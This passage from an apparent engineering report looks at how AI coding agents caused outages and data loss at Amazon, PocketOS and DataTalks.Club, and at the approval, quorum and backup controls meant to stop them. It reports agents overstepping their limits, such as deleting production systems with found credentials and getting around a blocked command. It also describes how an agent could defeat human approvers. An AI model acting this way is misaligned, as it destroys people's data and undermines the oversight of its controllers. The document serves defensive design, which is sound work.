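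Gergely adds in *Cloudflare’s latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes (again)* that gradual releases take a lot of work and make little sense for smaller companies. These companies can still list their dependencies, which takes much less work.

### Wider access and the reach test

Cloudflare has reported no case of an agent using or damaging its emergency paths. The concern that its changes might make this easier is an inference from what it has published separately about the paths and its agents.

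The case for wider access is strong. Suppose a company has 18 key services and an outage that requires work on all of them. Three people know each service, and each answers the phone 70% of the time, independently of the others. The company then has a 97% chance of reaching someone for any given service, but only a 61% chance of reaching someone for all 18. With six people per service, the chance of covering all 18 rises to 99%.

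But doubling the number of people with emergency access from 54 to 108 also adds risk. Suppose each person's laptop has a 0.5% chance of running an agent that an attacker has misled and that can use the person's emergency access. If the laptops are independent, the chance of at least one such laptop is about 24% with 54 people and 42% with 108. The 0.5% figure is invented, and the laptops would not really be independent if everyone used the same coding agent.

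A company can keep most of the benefit by giving many people emergency access but limiting each to the services they know. A misled agent could then reach one service instead of 18. Cloudflare has not said whether its new paths work this way or how many people can use them.

Agents are common at Cloudflare. *The AI engineering stack we built internally* (Thakur, Roe-Meschke and Bhatia) reports that 93% of the company's research and development staff used AI coding tools in a 30-day period. According to *WriteGuard* (Roe-Meschke and Johnson), agents that use Cloudflare's internal tool servers have the permissions of the employee they work for. Cloudflare chose this over separate agent accounts partly to keep it clear which person is responsible.

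WriteGuard, the safeguard that Roe-Meschke and Johnson describe, gives each tool on these servers a risk level. It labels and logs the changes agents make, and blocks some actions completely. For example, it stops agents from merging code through these servers, because a merge usually starts a deployment. But as PPC Land's *cloudflare gateway blocks mcp calls that bypass approved portals* points out, such controls protect only the servers that have them. If an engineer keeps an emergency script on her laptop, an agent that can run commands there might start it without going through WriteGuard.

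In *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock proposes a stricter design for companies in general. Each agent would receive a credential that covers one task and expires when the task ends, and software outside the agent would enforce its limits. Under this design, an agent need not inherit its user's emergency rights. Silverlock also warns that an unused permission may exist for a rare recovery, so a person should decide whether to remove it.

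Cloudflare has not published who can edit the emergency scripts and proxies, or whether agents work on that code. It may have good reasons, since such details would help an attacker. But its AI code reviewer checks all of its code against the company's engineering standards. Reimann writes in *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI* that the long-term goal is for agents to propose fixes with increasing autonomy while engineers approve them. An engineer who approves a small cleanup to a script may not realize that the script is for emergencies. Each emergency script should therefore have a named owner who must approve every change to it.

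In an emergency, an engineer can override the AI reviewer and force approval of a proposed change by writing "break glass" in a comment, according to sysdesign-wiki, a site that summarizes engineering articles. WriteGuard lets agents comment on proposed changes, with a label that identifies the agent. The override should ignore comments with this label, if it does not already.

Cloudflare also uses automation to keep the emergency paths working. If the automation can repair the paths, it can also break them, and so can any agent that can edit its code. A safer design limits the automation to signing in to a harmless copy of the service through each path and reporting the result, and leaves any repairs to a person.

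The same caution applies after an emergency. Cloudflare staff normally make important changes to production accounts through code that a colleague has reviewed, but during an incident they sometimes edit the settings directly. *Shifting left at enterprise scale* (Catelli, Pesek and Pitts) describes a service that constantly compares the live settings with the code and opens a ticket for the responsible team when the two differ. Such a service could also alert a company when someone removes a name from the emergency access list. But an agent told to correct every difference automatically could undo an emergency repair while engineers were still working on it.

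## Amazon's Kiro outage: the missing second approver

In December 2025, customers in one of Amazon's two cloud regions in mainland China could not use AWS Cost Explorer, which shows them their spending. An AI agent had been working on the system with an engineer's permissions, and no second person had to approve what it did. Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about whether the agent was to blame.

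### Two accounts of one outage

The newspaper published its report in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarizes the report, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make certain changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of their operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need the second person's approval that Amazon would normally require.

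The Financial Times also described a second incident, involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. A senior AWS employee told the paper that in both cases engineers had let the agent resolve an issue on its own, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. The event affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a command typed by hand. It has since made peer review mandatory for production access. It called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", although it had earlier told reporters only that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service.

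Amazon calls the event brief but does not say how long it lasted. The 13-hour figure comes from the newspaper's sources. Either way, the damage was small, because a customer loses very little by being unable to look up a cloud bill for half a day.

### What the permissions allowed

The two accounts agree on the most important point, that Kiro's access was too broad. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and the newspaper reported that Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer.

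Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes Amazon calling the incident "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". Amazon is right about the remedy, since a narrower role would have stopped the deletion whether it came from Kiro, a script or the engineer. Its explanation of the cause is less convincing. Few engineers would delete a live system to repair it, so an engineer can hold an excessive permission for years without causing an outage. An agent that attempts such a repair can cause one with the same permission. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no figures.

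Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorization before taking any action, unless the user changes that setting. But the request goes to the engineer who assigned the task, who may catch an error but is not a second approver. Amazon did not say in its statement whether the engineer had turned the requests off or agreed to the deletion.

The dispute resumed a month later, when Amazon's retail website had several outages. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone removed the reference to AI before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon said that only one incident involved AI, and that its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have. It had given much the same explanation for Cost Explorer. If that explanation is correct, Amazon's permissions were too broad more than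 once, at a time when the company wanted 80% of its developers to use Kiro every week.

### Two people for one action

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) is a catalogue of safeguards for US federal agencies that many companies also use. Under its general rule of separation of duties, an organization lists the duties that different people should perform and sets permissions to match, so that nobody can abuse their authority without an accomplice. For example, the staff who administer access should not also administer the audit records.

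NIST warns that violations can span several systems, so an organization has to consider all of them together. Suppose an agent manages roles in the identity provider and also deletes old logs in a storage service. Each permission looks reasonable to the team that granted it, but together they let the agent give itself access and erase the evidence.

Dual authorization is a stricter rule for individual actions. The organization chooses certain commands, and the system runs them only after two authorized people approve. For system changes, *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*, as copied on myctrl.tools, requires both people to be skilled enough to tell whether the change is correct. The catalogue also offers dual authorization for destroying backups. NIST suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder.

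A two-person rule can be dangerous in an emergency. NIST tells organizations to consider this risk where public safety depends on an immediate response, and a separate NIST control provides for an audited override under conditions set in advance. A sensible compromise is to require two people to delete a live system but only one to stop an agent. Stopping an agent unnecessarily usually wastes some working time, while an unnecessary deletion may be permanent.

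Two other rules in the catalogue apply to permissions. The first limits people and programs to the access their tasks require. The second stops chosen software from running with more privileges than the person who runs it. If the Financial Times is right that Kiro had exactly the engineer's permissions, Kiro's access complied with the second rule but probably broke the first. A company that checks only whether its agents exceed their users' permissions would have missed the problem.

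NIST is now adapting the catalogue to AI, with separate guidelines for single agents and for groups of agents that work together.

### How an agent gets past the second person

An agent that inherits an engineer's permissions can act without approval wherever the engineer can. Many companies require a second approver in their deployment pipeline but also let some engineers change live systems directly for urgent repairs. An agent with such an engineer's permissions may take the direct route because it is shorter. The live system should therefore require a second approver whether a command comes through the pipeline or directly.

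An agent may also be able to act as the approver. Suppose one agent proposes a change from an engineer's session, and a second agent, which reviews code on a colleague's behalf, approves it from the colleague's session. The log shows two names, but no person has looked at the change. If both agents run on the same model and read the same misleading ticket, they may well make the same mistake. Requiring each approver to touch a hardware key for every approval would prevent an agent from approving a change by itself.

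Malik and colleagues go further in the Microsoft system for managing cloud networks. Changes to production there can require approval from several people, and agents cannot start a request for that approval. The team reasons that a system with unpredictable behavior should never be able to authorize its own high-risk operations, however good its record. The ban is stricter than this reasoning requires, since an agent could request approval without being able to grant it. But the ban means a person has to understand the change well enough to ask for it. It also slows the response when nobody is at work.

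Even when both approvers are people, they may rely on a summary the agent wrote. For example, "Recreate the environment with clean settings" doesn't mention that the existing environment will be deleted. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), a design for securing agents that run Kubernetes clusters, lists misleading summaries among the risks it reduces but cannot remove.

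If two approvers each catch 80% of bad requests and judge them independently, both will miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). But if both read the same summary and it omits the deletion, they will probably both miss it, so the second approver adds almost no protection.

This can happen without an attacker influencing the agent. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) links the retail site's crashes to "inaccurate advice" that an AI agent took from an old wiki. An approver who checked such advice against the same wiki would find that the two matched.

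Podala Narasimha also warns of approval fatigue. People who receive dozens of requests a day tend to approve them without reading, so a company should reserve dual authorization for the few actions that could do serious harm.

### Approval for one exact action

A vague approval, such as "fix the billing environment", lets the agent choose how to do it. Podala Narasimha's design instead ties each approval to one command. All the agent's requests pass through a gateway, a program that can allow, refuse or hold them.

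1. The agent asks to use a tool with particular arguments, for example to restart the checkout service in production.
2. The gateway holds the request and shows an approver who asked, the reason, the exact arguments and the result of a dry run, which lists what the command would change.
3. If the approver agrees, the gateway stores the approval with an expiry time and a hash of the tool and its arguments. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of text, and changing even one character of the text gives a different fingerprint.
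4. The gateway lets a command through only if its hash matches the approved one and the approval has not expired.

An agent therefore cannot get approval to restart a service and then use that approval to delete one. The dry run also gives approvers something to read besides the agent's summary, as long as the agent does not produce the dry run itself.

A matching hash does not prevent the agent from repeating an approved command. After Kiro had deleted and recreated an environment, a second command to delete the environment by the same name would have the same hash and would destroy the replacement. Each approval should therefore work only once. The system can also change between the approval and the command, so an environment that was empty at noon may hold customer data by three o'clock. A short expiry time reduces this risk. Including the environment's current version number in the hash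 would reduce it further, because any change to the environment would then cancel the approval.

The design is stricter about deletion. An agent needs approval to delete anything in a development system and cannot delete anything in production. The cluster enforces the production ban separately, so it still applies if the agent gets around the gateway. These rules would have blocked Kiro's deletion without anyone having to judge it. But for other risky changes, the design describes approval by a single on-call engineer, which is not dual authorization if that engineer also assigned the task. Podala Narasimha has not yet measured how well the design works.

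### Opening a backup vault by quorum

AWS offers quorum approval for an emergency in which a company has lost control of the account that holds its backups. The backups have to be in a "logically air-gapped vault", a separate store that protects them from deletion. The approvers can open the vault to a different account, which the intruder or the misled agent has never been able to use. AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* recommends preparing as follows:

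1. The company creates a second AWS organization for recovery, with its own copy of Identity Center, Amazon's sign-in service.
2. An administrator there creates an approval team and sets the threshold, the number of members who must agree. Each member accepts an invitation in an approval portal, which is separate from the pages where staff manage backups.
3. The administrator shares the team with the account that owns the vault and with a clean recovery account.
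4. An administrator of the vault's account assigns the team to the vault.

In an emergency, the company then takes these steps:

1. Someone in the recovery account requests access to the vault, giving its identifier and a reason.
2. AWS opens an approval session and emails the team. The members sign in to the portal and approve or reject the request.
3. If enough members approve before the session expires, a read-only view of the vault appears in the recovery account, and staff restore the data from there.

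In a separate walkthrough, AWS recommends requiring at least two approvals and using an identity provider from a different vendor than the company's main one. The second provider only has to hold the approvers' accounts, so it need not cost much. AWS also tells approvers to confirm through another channel that a request is genuine, which helps if an agent or an intruder has gained access to the recovery account.

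Some preparation has to happen before an emergency. If the account that owns the team is also inaccessible, nobody can share the team with a new recovery account. The requester needs to know the vault's identifier, a long string of text, so AWS suggests storing copies in several places, including offline.

Assigning the first team to a vault requires no approval, but any later change needs the current team's consent. If a vault has no team, an agent with administrator rights in the vault's account could assign one that an attacker controls, and the company would need that team's consent to remove it. AWS provides a sample service control policy that prevents anyone from assigning a team other than the approved one.

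AWSBackupFullAccess, a ready-made set of permissions for managing backups, is another risk because it includes the right to start and cancel approval sessions. An agent that holds it for routine backup work might be able to cancel a recovery request, so the company should write a narrower set of permissions for agents.

The whole process depends on Identity Center, the service approvers must sign in through to use the portal. The approval teams exist only in Amazon's Virginia region, wherever the vault is, so another outage there like the one in October 2025 could delay a recovery by more than an hour. The connection problems in Virginia on November 15, 2026 also affected new AWS sign-ups, according to outages.live, so a company that had put off opening its recovery account until it needed one might have had to wait.

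A delay of that length is usually acceptable for restoring a large database, which can take many hours anyway, but it is much too long for an engineer trying to stop an agent that is deleting files. Multi-party approval therefore complements the sealed emergency accounts but cannot replace them.

### The quorum arithmetic

A good quorum rule is easy for the company to satisfy and hard for an attacker to satisfy. One formula covers both. If each of *n* approvers is available with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least *k* are available is

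P = Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* people from *n*. With three approvers who are each available 90% of the time, exactly two are available with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243, and all three with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. A two-of-three rule therefore succeeds 97.2% of the time.

An approver is compromised if an attacker has deceived the person or taken over the account. If each of three approvers has a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least two are compromised is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about 0.73%.

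| Rule | Enough approvers available | Enough approvers compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 90% | 5% |
| 2 of 2 | 81% | 0.25% |
| 2 of 3 | 97.2% | 0.73% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.12% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 2.3% |

The 5% and 90% are invented, but the comparison holds for other values. Three-of-five is easier for the company to satisfy than two-of-three, and harder for an attacker, whenever each approver is available more than half the time and compromised less than half the time. Adding people without raising the threshold, by going from two-of-three to two-of-five, makes the rule slightly easier for the company to satisfy and about three times as easy for the attacker.

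Availability is likely to be worse at night. If each approver answers only 60% of the time at 3 a.m., a three-of-five rule succeeds 68% of the time. Choosing approvers in different time zones would help more than adding a sixth person who sleeps at the same hours. AWS also recommends checking the team regularly, since people leave or change jobs. If two members of a three-of-five team have left without being replaced, all three remaining members must approve, and one missed call blocks a request.

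The same arithmetic applies to a key split among several holders, as at IANA, except that an approver has no share to lose.

### When one agent administers every approver's account

All of these figures depend on the approvers failing independently. Suppose instead that all five sign in through the company's usual identity provider, and one agent has full administrator rights there. The agent could reset each approver's password, register a new second factor for each, and approve a request five times without deceiving anybody.

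Let *q* be the probability that an attacker misleads this agent. The chance that the three-of-five quorum falls is now

*q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.00116.

If *q* is 5%, the result is about 5.1%, roughly 44 times higher than before and no better than having a single approver. If *q* is 1%, the result is 1.1%, still nearly ten times higher than before. Adding approvers cannot bring the result below *q*.

The agent could also block the quorum by mistake. An agent that closes the accounts of departing staff might work from a faulty list and disable the accounts of three of the five approvers. An outage of a shared sign-in service would also block the quorum. If the service is down 2% of the time, a three-of-five rule that would otherwise succeed 99.1% of the time succeeds 0.98 × 99.1% = 97.2% of the time, which is no better than a two-of-three rule without the shared service.

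An agent can do this without rights over the identity provider. If it manages email, it could intercept the approvers' password-reset messages. If it manages laptops, it could install software on the ones approvers use to sign in, then act in their sessions. A hardware key stops the email attack if nobody can reset the key by email, but it doesn't stop the laptop attack, because the approver may touch the key to approve a request that the software has altered.

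A company can test its own *k*-of-*n* rule by counting, for each agent, the approvers whose accounts, email or computers the agent can change. If the count reaches *k*, the agent can approve a request alone. If it reaches *n* − *k* + 1, the agent can block every request, because too few approvers remain. Under a three-of-five rule, both thresholds are three. Under a two-of-five rule, the agent can approve a request when the count reaches two and block one when it reaches four.

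Putting the approvers in a separate identity provider, as AWS recommends, lowers the count only if no agent also administers that provider. The approvers also need computers that the company's device-management agents cannot control. Two or three cheap laptops, kept with the hardware keys and used only for approvals, would be enough for most teams.

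## PocketOS, 2026: an agent deleted the database and its backups

PocketOS sells software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, and every recent backup the company could see disappeared with it. Nobody had to approve the deletion. PocketOS got its data back about two days later because its hosting company, Railway, had kept a copy that customers could not touch.

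### One request to the hosting company

The day after the deletion, PocketOS founder Jer Crane described it on X in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, the copy of a system that developers use for testing, when it came across a credential that did not match. Without being asked to delete anything, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database's files.

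To do this, the agent needed a token for Railway's API, which programs use to give Railway instructions. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove domain names, but it also allowed deleting volumes. The agent sent one request, and the API carried it out without requiring confirmation. The volume held the production database. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

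The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild the bookings from Stripe payment records, calendars and confirmation emails, which survived because other companies held them. Some recent customers were missing from the restored database, although Stripe was still billing them.

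When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. This "confession" attracted a lot of attention but is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model composes such an explanation afterwards, in response to the question. The rule it quoted is more useful evidence. It banned destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code, unless the user asked for them, so read literally it did not cover a request to a hosting company. A token that could only change domain names would have stopped the deletion however the agent interpreted its rules.

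### Where the two accounts differ

Railway replied the following week. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab agrees with Crane about the request and the token but describes Railway's safeguards differently.

| Question | Crane | Abdelwahab |
|---|---|---|
| What could the token do? | Everything, because Railway had no way to limit a token | Everything, because it was the broadest of four kinds of access |
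| Where were the backups? | In the same volume as the data | Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" in addition to any the customer schedules |
| Why did they vanish? | Deleting the volume deleted them | The request set off further deletions that made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard |

Both accounts are partly right about token scope. Railway's *Public API* lists tokens that cover a whole account, one workspace, or one environment (such as staging) within a project, so Crane overstates the problem by calling every token "effectively root". But none of these tokens is limited to one kind of action, such as changing domain names. A staging-only token should have prevented the loss, but a production token might still have allowed it. Abdelwahab concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious.

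Crane's description of the backups matches Railway's *Backups* documentation, which still warns that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. Crane was describing the copies a customer can see, but Railway had another copy that he could not see. Railway has not said exactly which copy it used. If the ordinary backups only looked unavailable, some of them may have survived too.

### The undo that the API lacked

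Since August 2025, Railway had kept deleted volumes recoverable for 48 hours (*Changelog #0252*, 2025), but only if they were deleted in its web dashboard. The API still deleted volumes immediately, even though programs can do far more damage in a minute than a person clicking a button.

Railway's staff already knew that API and dashboard deletions worked differently. On April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer found two volumes attached to the same place in a database service and used the API to delete the wrong one, which contained the production data. In the thread *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a Railway employee replied that the API deletes immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour window covers only deletions made in the dashboard. The employee did not mention disaster backups in that reply. If Railway was already keeping them for every customer,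 a copy may have existed, but nothing in the thread shows whether anyone looked.

Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane was in touch with Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, by Sunday, and that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of that contact. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete. Most of the two days was therefore spent getting the right person to start the restoration. A Railway spokeswoman told Chandler that a support engineer had thought someone was already working on the ticket (*AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, 2026).

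Railway has since made volumes deleted through the API recoverable for 48 hours too, according to its *Changelog #0288*, and it also delays deleting their backups. The window seems to be fixed. In August, a customer complained in the thread *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (alfer-svg, 2026) that a volume would not go away. Railway's support bot answered that the window could not be shortened and that staff could not speed up the deletion, so an agent can't get around the delay by writing to support.

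Other customers can't count on the same recovery. When persone950 asked in *Database Recovery* for help with a database deleted by mistake, the bot replied that Railway does not recover data lost through a user's own actions.

### DataTalks.Club: the same loss on Amazon's cloud

Two months earlier, another coding agent had deleted the course platform of DataTalks.Club, a community that teaches data engineering. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by the founder, Grigorev, shows that it took several mistakes in a row to cause the loss, although Fortune traces it to a small setup mistake on a new laptop.

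Alexey Grigorev managed the platform with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources according to written descriptions. Terraform keeps a state file, which lists the resources it is responsible for. On the night of February 26, 2026, the following happened:

1. Grigorev wanted to add a second website to the platform's Terraform setup, which would save $5 to $10 a month. His agent, Claude Code, advised him to keep the two separate, but he went ahead.
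2. The state file was still on his old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the cloud as empty and started to create everything again. Grigorev stopped it partway.
3. He told the agent to delete only the new duplicates. While it worked, he copied the old Terraform folder, including the state file, to the new laptop.
4. The agent unpacked the folder, so the state file now listed the production system. Grigorev did not notice.
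5. The agent suggested "terraform destroy", which deletes everything in the state file, as a cleaner way to finish. Grigorev let it run.

The command deleted the network, the servers and a database with two and a half years of coursework. Grigorev expected to restore the previous night's backup, but Amazon had deleted the automated backups along with the database. He teaches Terraform, but says in an interview for Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that he had not known Amazon does this.

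His support plan did not let him report a technical fault, so he upgraded, which added about 10% to his bill. Support replied in about 40 minutes and found a backup that he could not see in his account. Amazon made it available 24 hours after the deletion. One table had 1,943,200 rows.

The PocketOS agent used a credential that nobody had given it for the task. The DataTalks.Club agent ran a command that its user had seen and accepted, but a change to the state file had changed what the command would do. An approval tied to the exact text of the command would not have caught that change, because the text was the same. A dry run just before the command ran would have listed the production database among the things to delete.

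In both cases, the customer's credentials gave no access to the surviving copy, so an agent using them could not delete it. But the customers could not restore the copy themselves either, and neither had known it existed. A company can deliberately set up the same protection with a copy it knows about and has practiced restoring.

Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform does not manage, and every night a script restores the latest one to a new database and runs a simple query on it. He also turned on deletion protection, though he notes that a command can turn it off. He kept everything in one Amazon account because separate accounts seemed too much work for one person, so an agent with full rights in that account could still delete the database and the backups.

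He does not think blocking particular commands would solve this. He had read about an agent that, when barred from using the usual deletion command, wrote a short program to do the same thing. He concludes that agents should have no access to production.

### How long a deletion should wait

Delayed deletion hides the data at once but destroys it only after a set period, during which someone can bring it back. It works only if

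time to notice the loss + time to start the recovery < length of the delay.

PocketOS noticed within minutes because its customers could not work. Other losses take longer to notice. Suppose an agent deletes a billing archive at 18:00 on a Friday before a holiday weekend, and an accountant looks for it at 09:00 on Tuesday. By then 87 hours have passed, and a 48-hour recovery window would have closed 39 hours earlier.

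Even a seven-day window can be too short. If the agent deletes the archive at 18:00 on December 24 and the office reopens at 09:00 on January 2, 207 hours have passed, and the window closed after 168. A 14-day window would leave more than five days to act, so two weeks is a better default than two days for data that people rarely open.

Alerts help a company notice a problem sooner. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups* recommends an alert for any attempt at mass deletion, whether or not it succeeds, and whenever backups stop or their retention period changes. The alert has to arrive even if an intruder controls the company's own systems. Railway emails the customer a restoration link after a deletion in the dashboard. That email should go to a mailbox that no agent manages.

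The delay must also cover every way of destroying the data, and providers often cover only some. In May 2026, a customer replaced the contents of a volume by mistake. The answer in the thread *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026) was that the 48-hour window applies to deleting a volume, but nothing could be done if the customer had wiped the volume.

Another customer ran a database command that deletes a whole group of tables. In docrocket-mad's *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the customer cited PocketOS and asked for the same rescue. According to a reply, Railway could undo the deletion of a volume but not a command run inside a working database. An agent with a database password can run the same command, so delayed deletion at the host does not protect against it.

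Nobody who can delete the data should also be able to end the delay early. The NCSC therefore advises that customer accounts should not be able to delete anything from the area where the provider holds deleted data.

### Backups that nobody can delete

A retention lock is a setting, enforced by the storage service, that stops anyone from deleting a backup before a set date. The backup will still be available if somebody notices the loss before that date.

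AWS offers two kinds of lock on a backup vault, the container that holds a company's backups. In governance mode, anyone with the right permission can remove the lock, so it protects against an agent with narrow permissions but not one with administrator rights. In compliance mode, no one can remove the lock or delete a backup early, including the account's root user and Amazon itself.

A compliance lock blocks deletions from the start, but it becomes permanent only after a grace period of at least three days. Until then, the company or an agent with the right permission can still change or cancel it. The vault already appears as "Locked" during this period, so an auditor should check the date the lock becomes permanent.

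The lock also has gaps that an agent could open by accident:

- *New backups.* The lock protects existing backups but does not create new ones. If an agent turns off a backup schedule and each backup lasts 35 days, the vault will be empty five weeks later.
- *Retention limits.* A vault can have a minimum and a maximum retention period, and new backups outside those limits fail. An agent that shortens the retention period to save money could stop all new backups without touching the old ones.
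- *Account closure.* If someone closes the Amazon account, Amazon keeps the contents for 90 days, then deletes them in spite of the lock.
- *Restoring.* An agent can disable a server image, which temporarily blocks a restore from it even though the backup is intact. Someone has to enable the image again first.

A company can deal with the first two by having an independent program check daily that a new backup has arrived. That program needs permission only to read the list of backups.

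Nobody can delete a locked backup, so an agent that sets too long a retention period can leave the company with a large bill. Amazon allows a retention period of up to 36,500 days, about 100 years. If an agent stores 10,000 GB for that long at an assumed price of $0.05 per GB per month, the company owes $500 a month for 1,200 months, or $600,000. Every locked vault should therefore have a maximum retention period. With a maximum of 35 days, the same mistake costs less than $600.

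### A recovery account outside production

The locked vault may still be in the same account as the systems that agents administer, where the agents can interfere with everything else in that account. A recovery account is a separate account that holds the backups and the rules for restoring them. It is outside production's trust boundary, so a production administrator has no power over it.

AWS's *Logically air-gapped vault* describes a vault designed for this purpose. An air gap normally means two systems have no network connection. Here the gap is "logical" because permissions create the separation. The customer owns the vault and decides who may restore from it, but Amazon stores the backups in its own account. The vault is always locked in compliance mode, with a minimum retention period of seven days. Other accounts can restore from it directly if the customer shares it with them.

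This resembles the copy that rescued DataTalks.Club, except that the company knows about it and can get it without a support ticket. But AWS warns that if an intruder gains root access to the account that owns the vault, the backups may become inaccessible, though they remain safe. Quorum approval, discussed with the Kiro outage, can give a different account access to the vault.

A guide that AWS published in May 2026 adds a third account, where the company rebuilds its system before moving customers across. The account has no trust relationship or network connection with production and no link to the internet, so if a backup contains an attacker's program, it cannot spread from there.

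Under the guide, the new environment gets its servers, networks and permissions from code that people have reviewed, and its business data from a backup. Its passwords, tokens and certificates are new, because an intruder or an agent may have copied the old ones. At PocketOS, the token was still in a file after the deletion. Restoring the database before revoking that token would have left the new copy open to the same deletion request.

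The guide assumes that the code describing servers and permissions is trustworthy, which is a large assumption at a company where agents write that code. If an agent weakens a permission in the code, a later rebuild will reproduce the weakened permission. The recovery account should therefore hold a copy of the code that only people can update.

An isolated environment is more than a simple mistake requires. If an agent deletes one database and the logs show that it did nothing else, the company can revoke the credential and restore the data in place, which is faster. Isolation makes more sense after a prompt injection, when nobody knows what else the agent changed.

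Amazon's guide places all three accounts in one organization. An agent with power over its management account could weaken the rules protecting the recovery account, so the earlier advice to keep agents out of the management account also applies here.

### A copy with another provider

A customer's agents cannot reach Amazon's vault, but a mistake by Amazon could still affect it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) describes a $124 billion fund that would have lost everything it stored with Google Cloud if it had not also kept a backup with another company. Copies in several Google regions did not help. An update to the article adds that Google Cloud blocked Railway's account on May 20, 2026, taking Railway offline. This happened less than a month after Railway rescued PocketOS. A Railway customer who needed a disaster backup that day might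 have had to wait.

Keeping backups with a second provider need not cost much. At Railway's file storage price of $0.015 per GB per month, 30 daily copies of a 20 GB database would cost $9 a month. Crane's customers lost a weekend's normal business, and Grigorev took his risk to save about $9 a month.

Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* gives a script that exports a database every night and explains that only such exports survive the deletion of a volume or project. But the guide first tells readers to create storage for the exports in the same project as the database. An agent with a token for the whole account could probably delete both the database and the exports. Storage outside Railway, which the guide gives as an alternative, is much safer.

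Railway suggests having the script delete old exports, so the script's credential must be able to delete backups. An agent that finds this credential could delete all of them. The storage service should instead remove old copies on its own schedule, and the script's credential should only be able to add new ones.

Deciding in advance how to reach the provider also helps. The NCSC suggests that the company keep a passphrase on paper that the provider will accept by phone. PocketOS had no such arrangement and contacted its provider through public posts.

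### When the backup contains the damage

If an agent deletes or alters data before a backup is made, all these protections will preserve the damaged version.

In June 2026, a Railway customer with a website about dentists had an empty production database and two locked backups from April, each about 1.1 GB. mycal2's *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected* describes how every attempt to restore them failed and Railway's staff twice said that the data was safe. The staff later found that somebody or something had deleted the rows before the first backup, so neither backup contained any records despite its size. Engineers rebuilt the details of nine dental practices from traces on the disk, but some large fields were lost.

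Suppose an agent starts to write wrong prices into a database. To recover the correct ones, the company has to keep backups for longer than it takes to notice the errors. Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 days and monthly ones for 89 days.

| Someone notices after | Newest backup with the right prices |
|---|---|
| 3 days | A daily one, 3 to 4 days old |
| 10 days | A weekly one, 10 to 17 days old |
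| 40 days | A monthly one, 40 to 70 days old |
| 90 days | None |

Companies should keep backups for a set period rather than keep a set number of copies. If a company keeps only its last 30 backups and a faulty script makes one every minute, the script will replace every good copy in half an hour. The NCSC gives the same advice because an attacker could do this on purpose.

An old backup also lacks any data written after it was made, so it is usually better to restore it beside the live database and copy back only the damaged records. Railway offers continuous archiving for this, which can recreate a database as it was at any moment in roughly the last four weeks. Someone has to turn it on before the damage occurs and check that it works. The customer who asked for help in *Database Recovery* had turned it on but found that it contained no backups.

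A backup that opens may still have missing or wrong data, so its contents need checking too. Grigorev's nightly query counts the rows in one table, so it would catch an empty table but not wrong prices. A company could also compare yesterday's total sales in the restored copy with its payment provider's figure, which an agent working on the database cannot change. Amazon recommends that after an attack, a company start with the newest backup from before the first sign of trouble, run such checks, and go back one backup at a time until one passes.

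### The encryption key

Providers usually encrypt backups, so deleting the key makes the backup useless. The retention lock does not help, because it only keeps the file from being deleted. A key that only backups use may well look unused, so if it is in the production account, an agent that cleans up unused keys could destroy months of backups with one request.

Amazon's air-gapped vault uses a key that Amazon owns by default, and Amazon recommends keeping that default. No agent at the company can then delete the key, but the company depends on Amazon for both the key and the data. A company that needs its own key should keep it in a different account, as Amazon advises.

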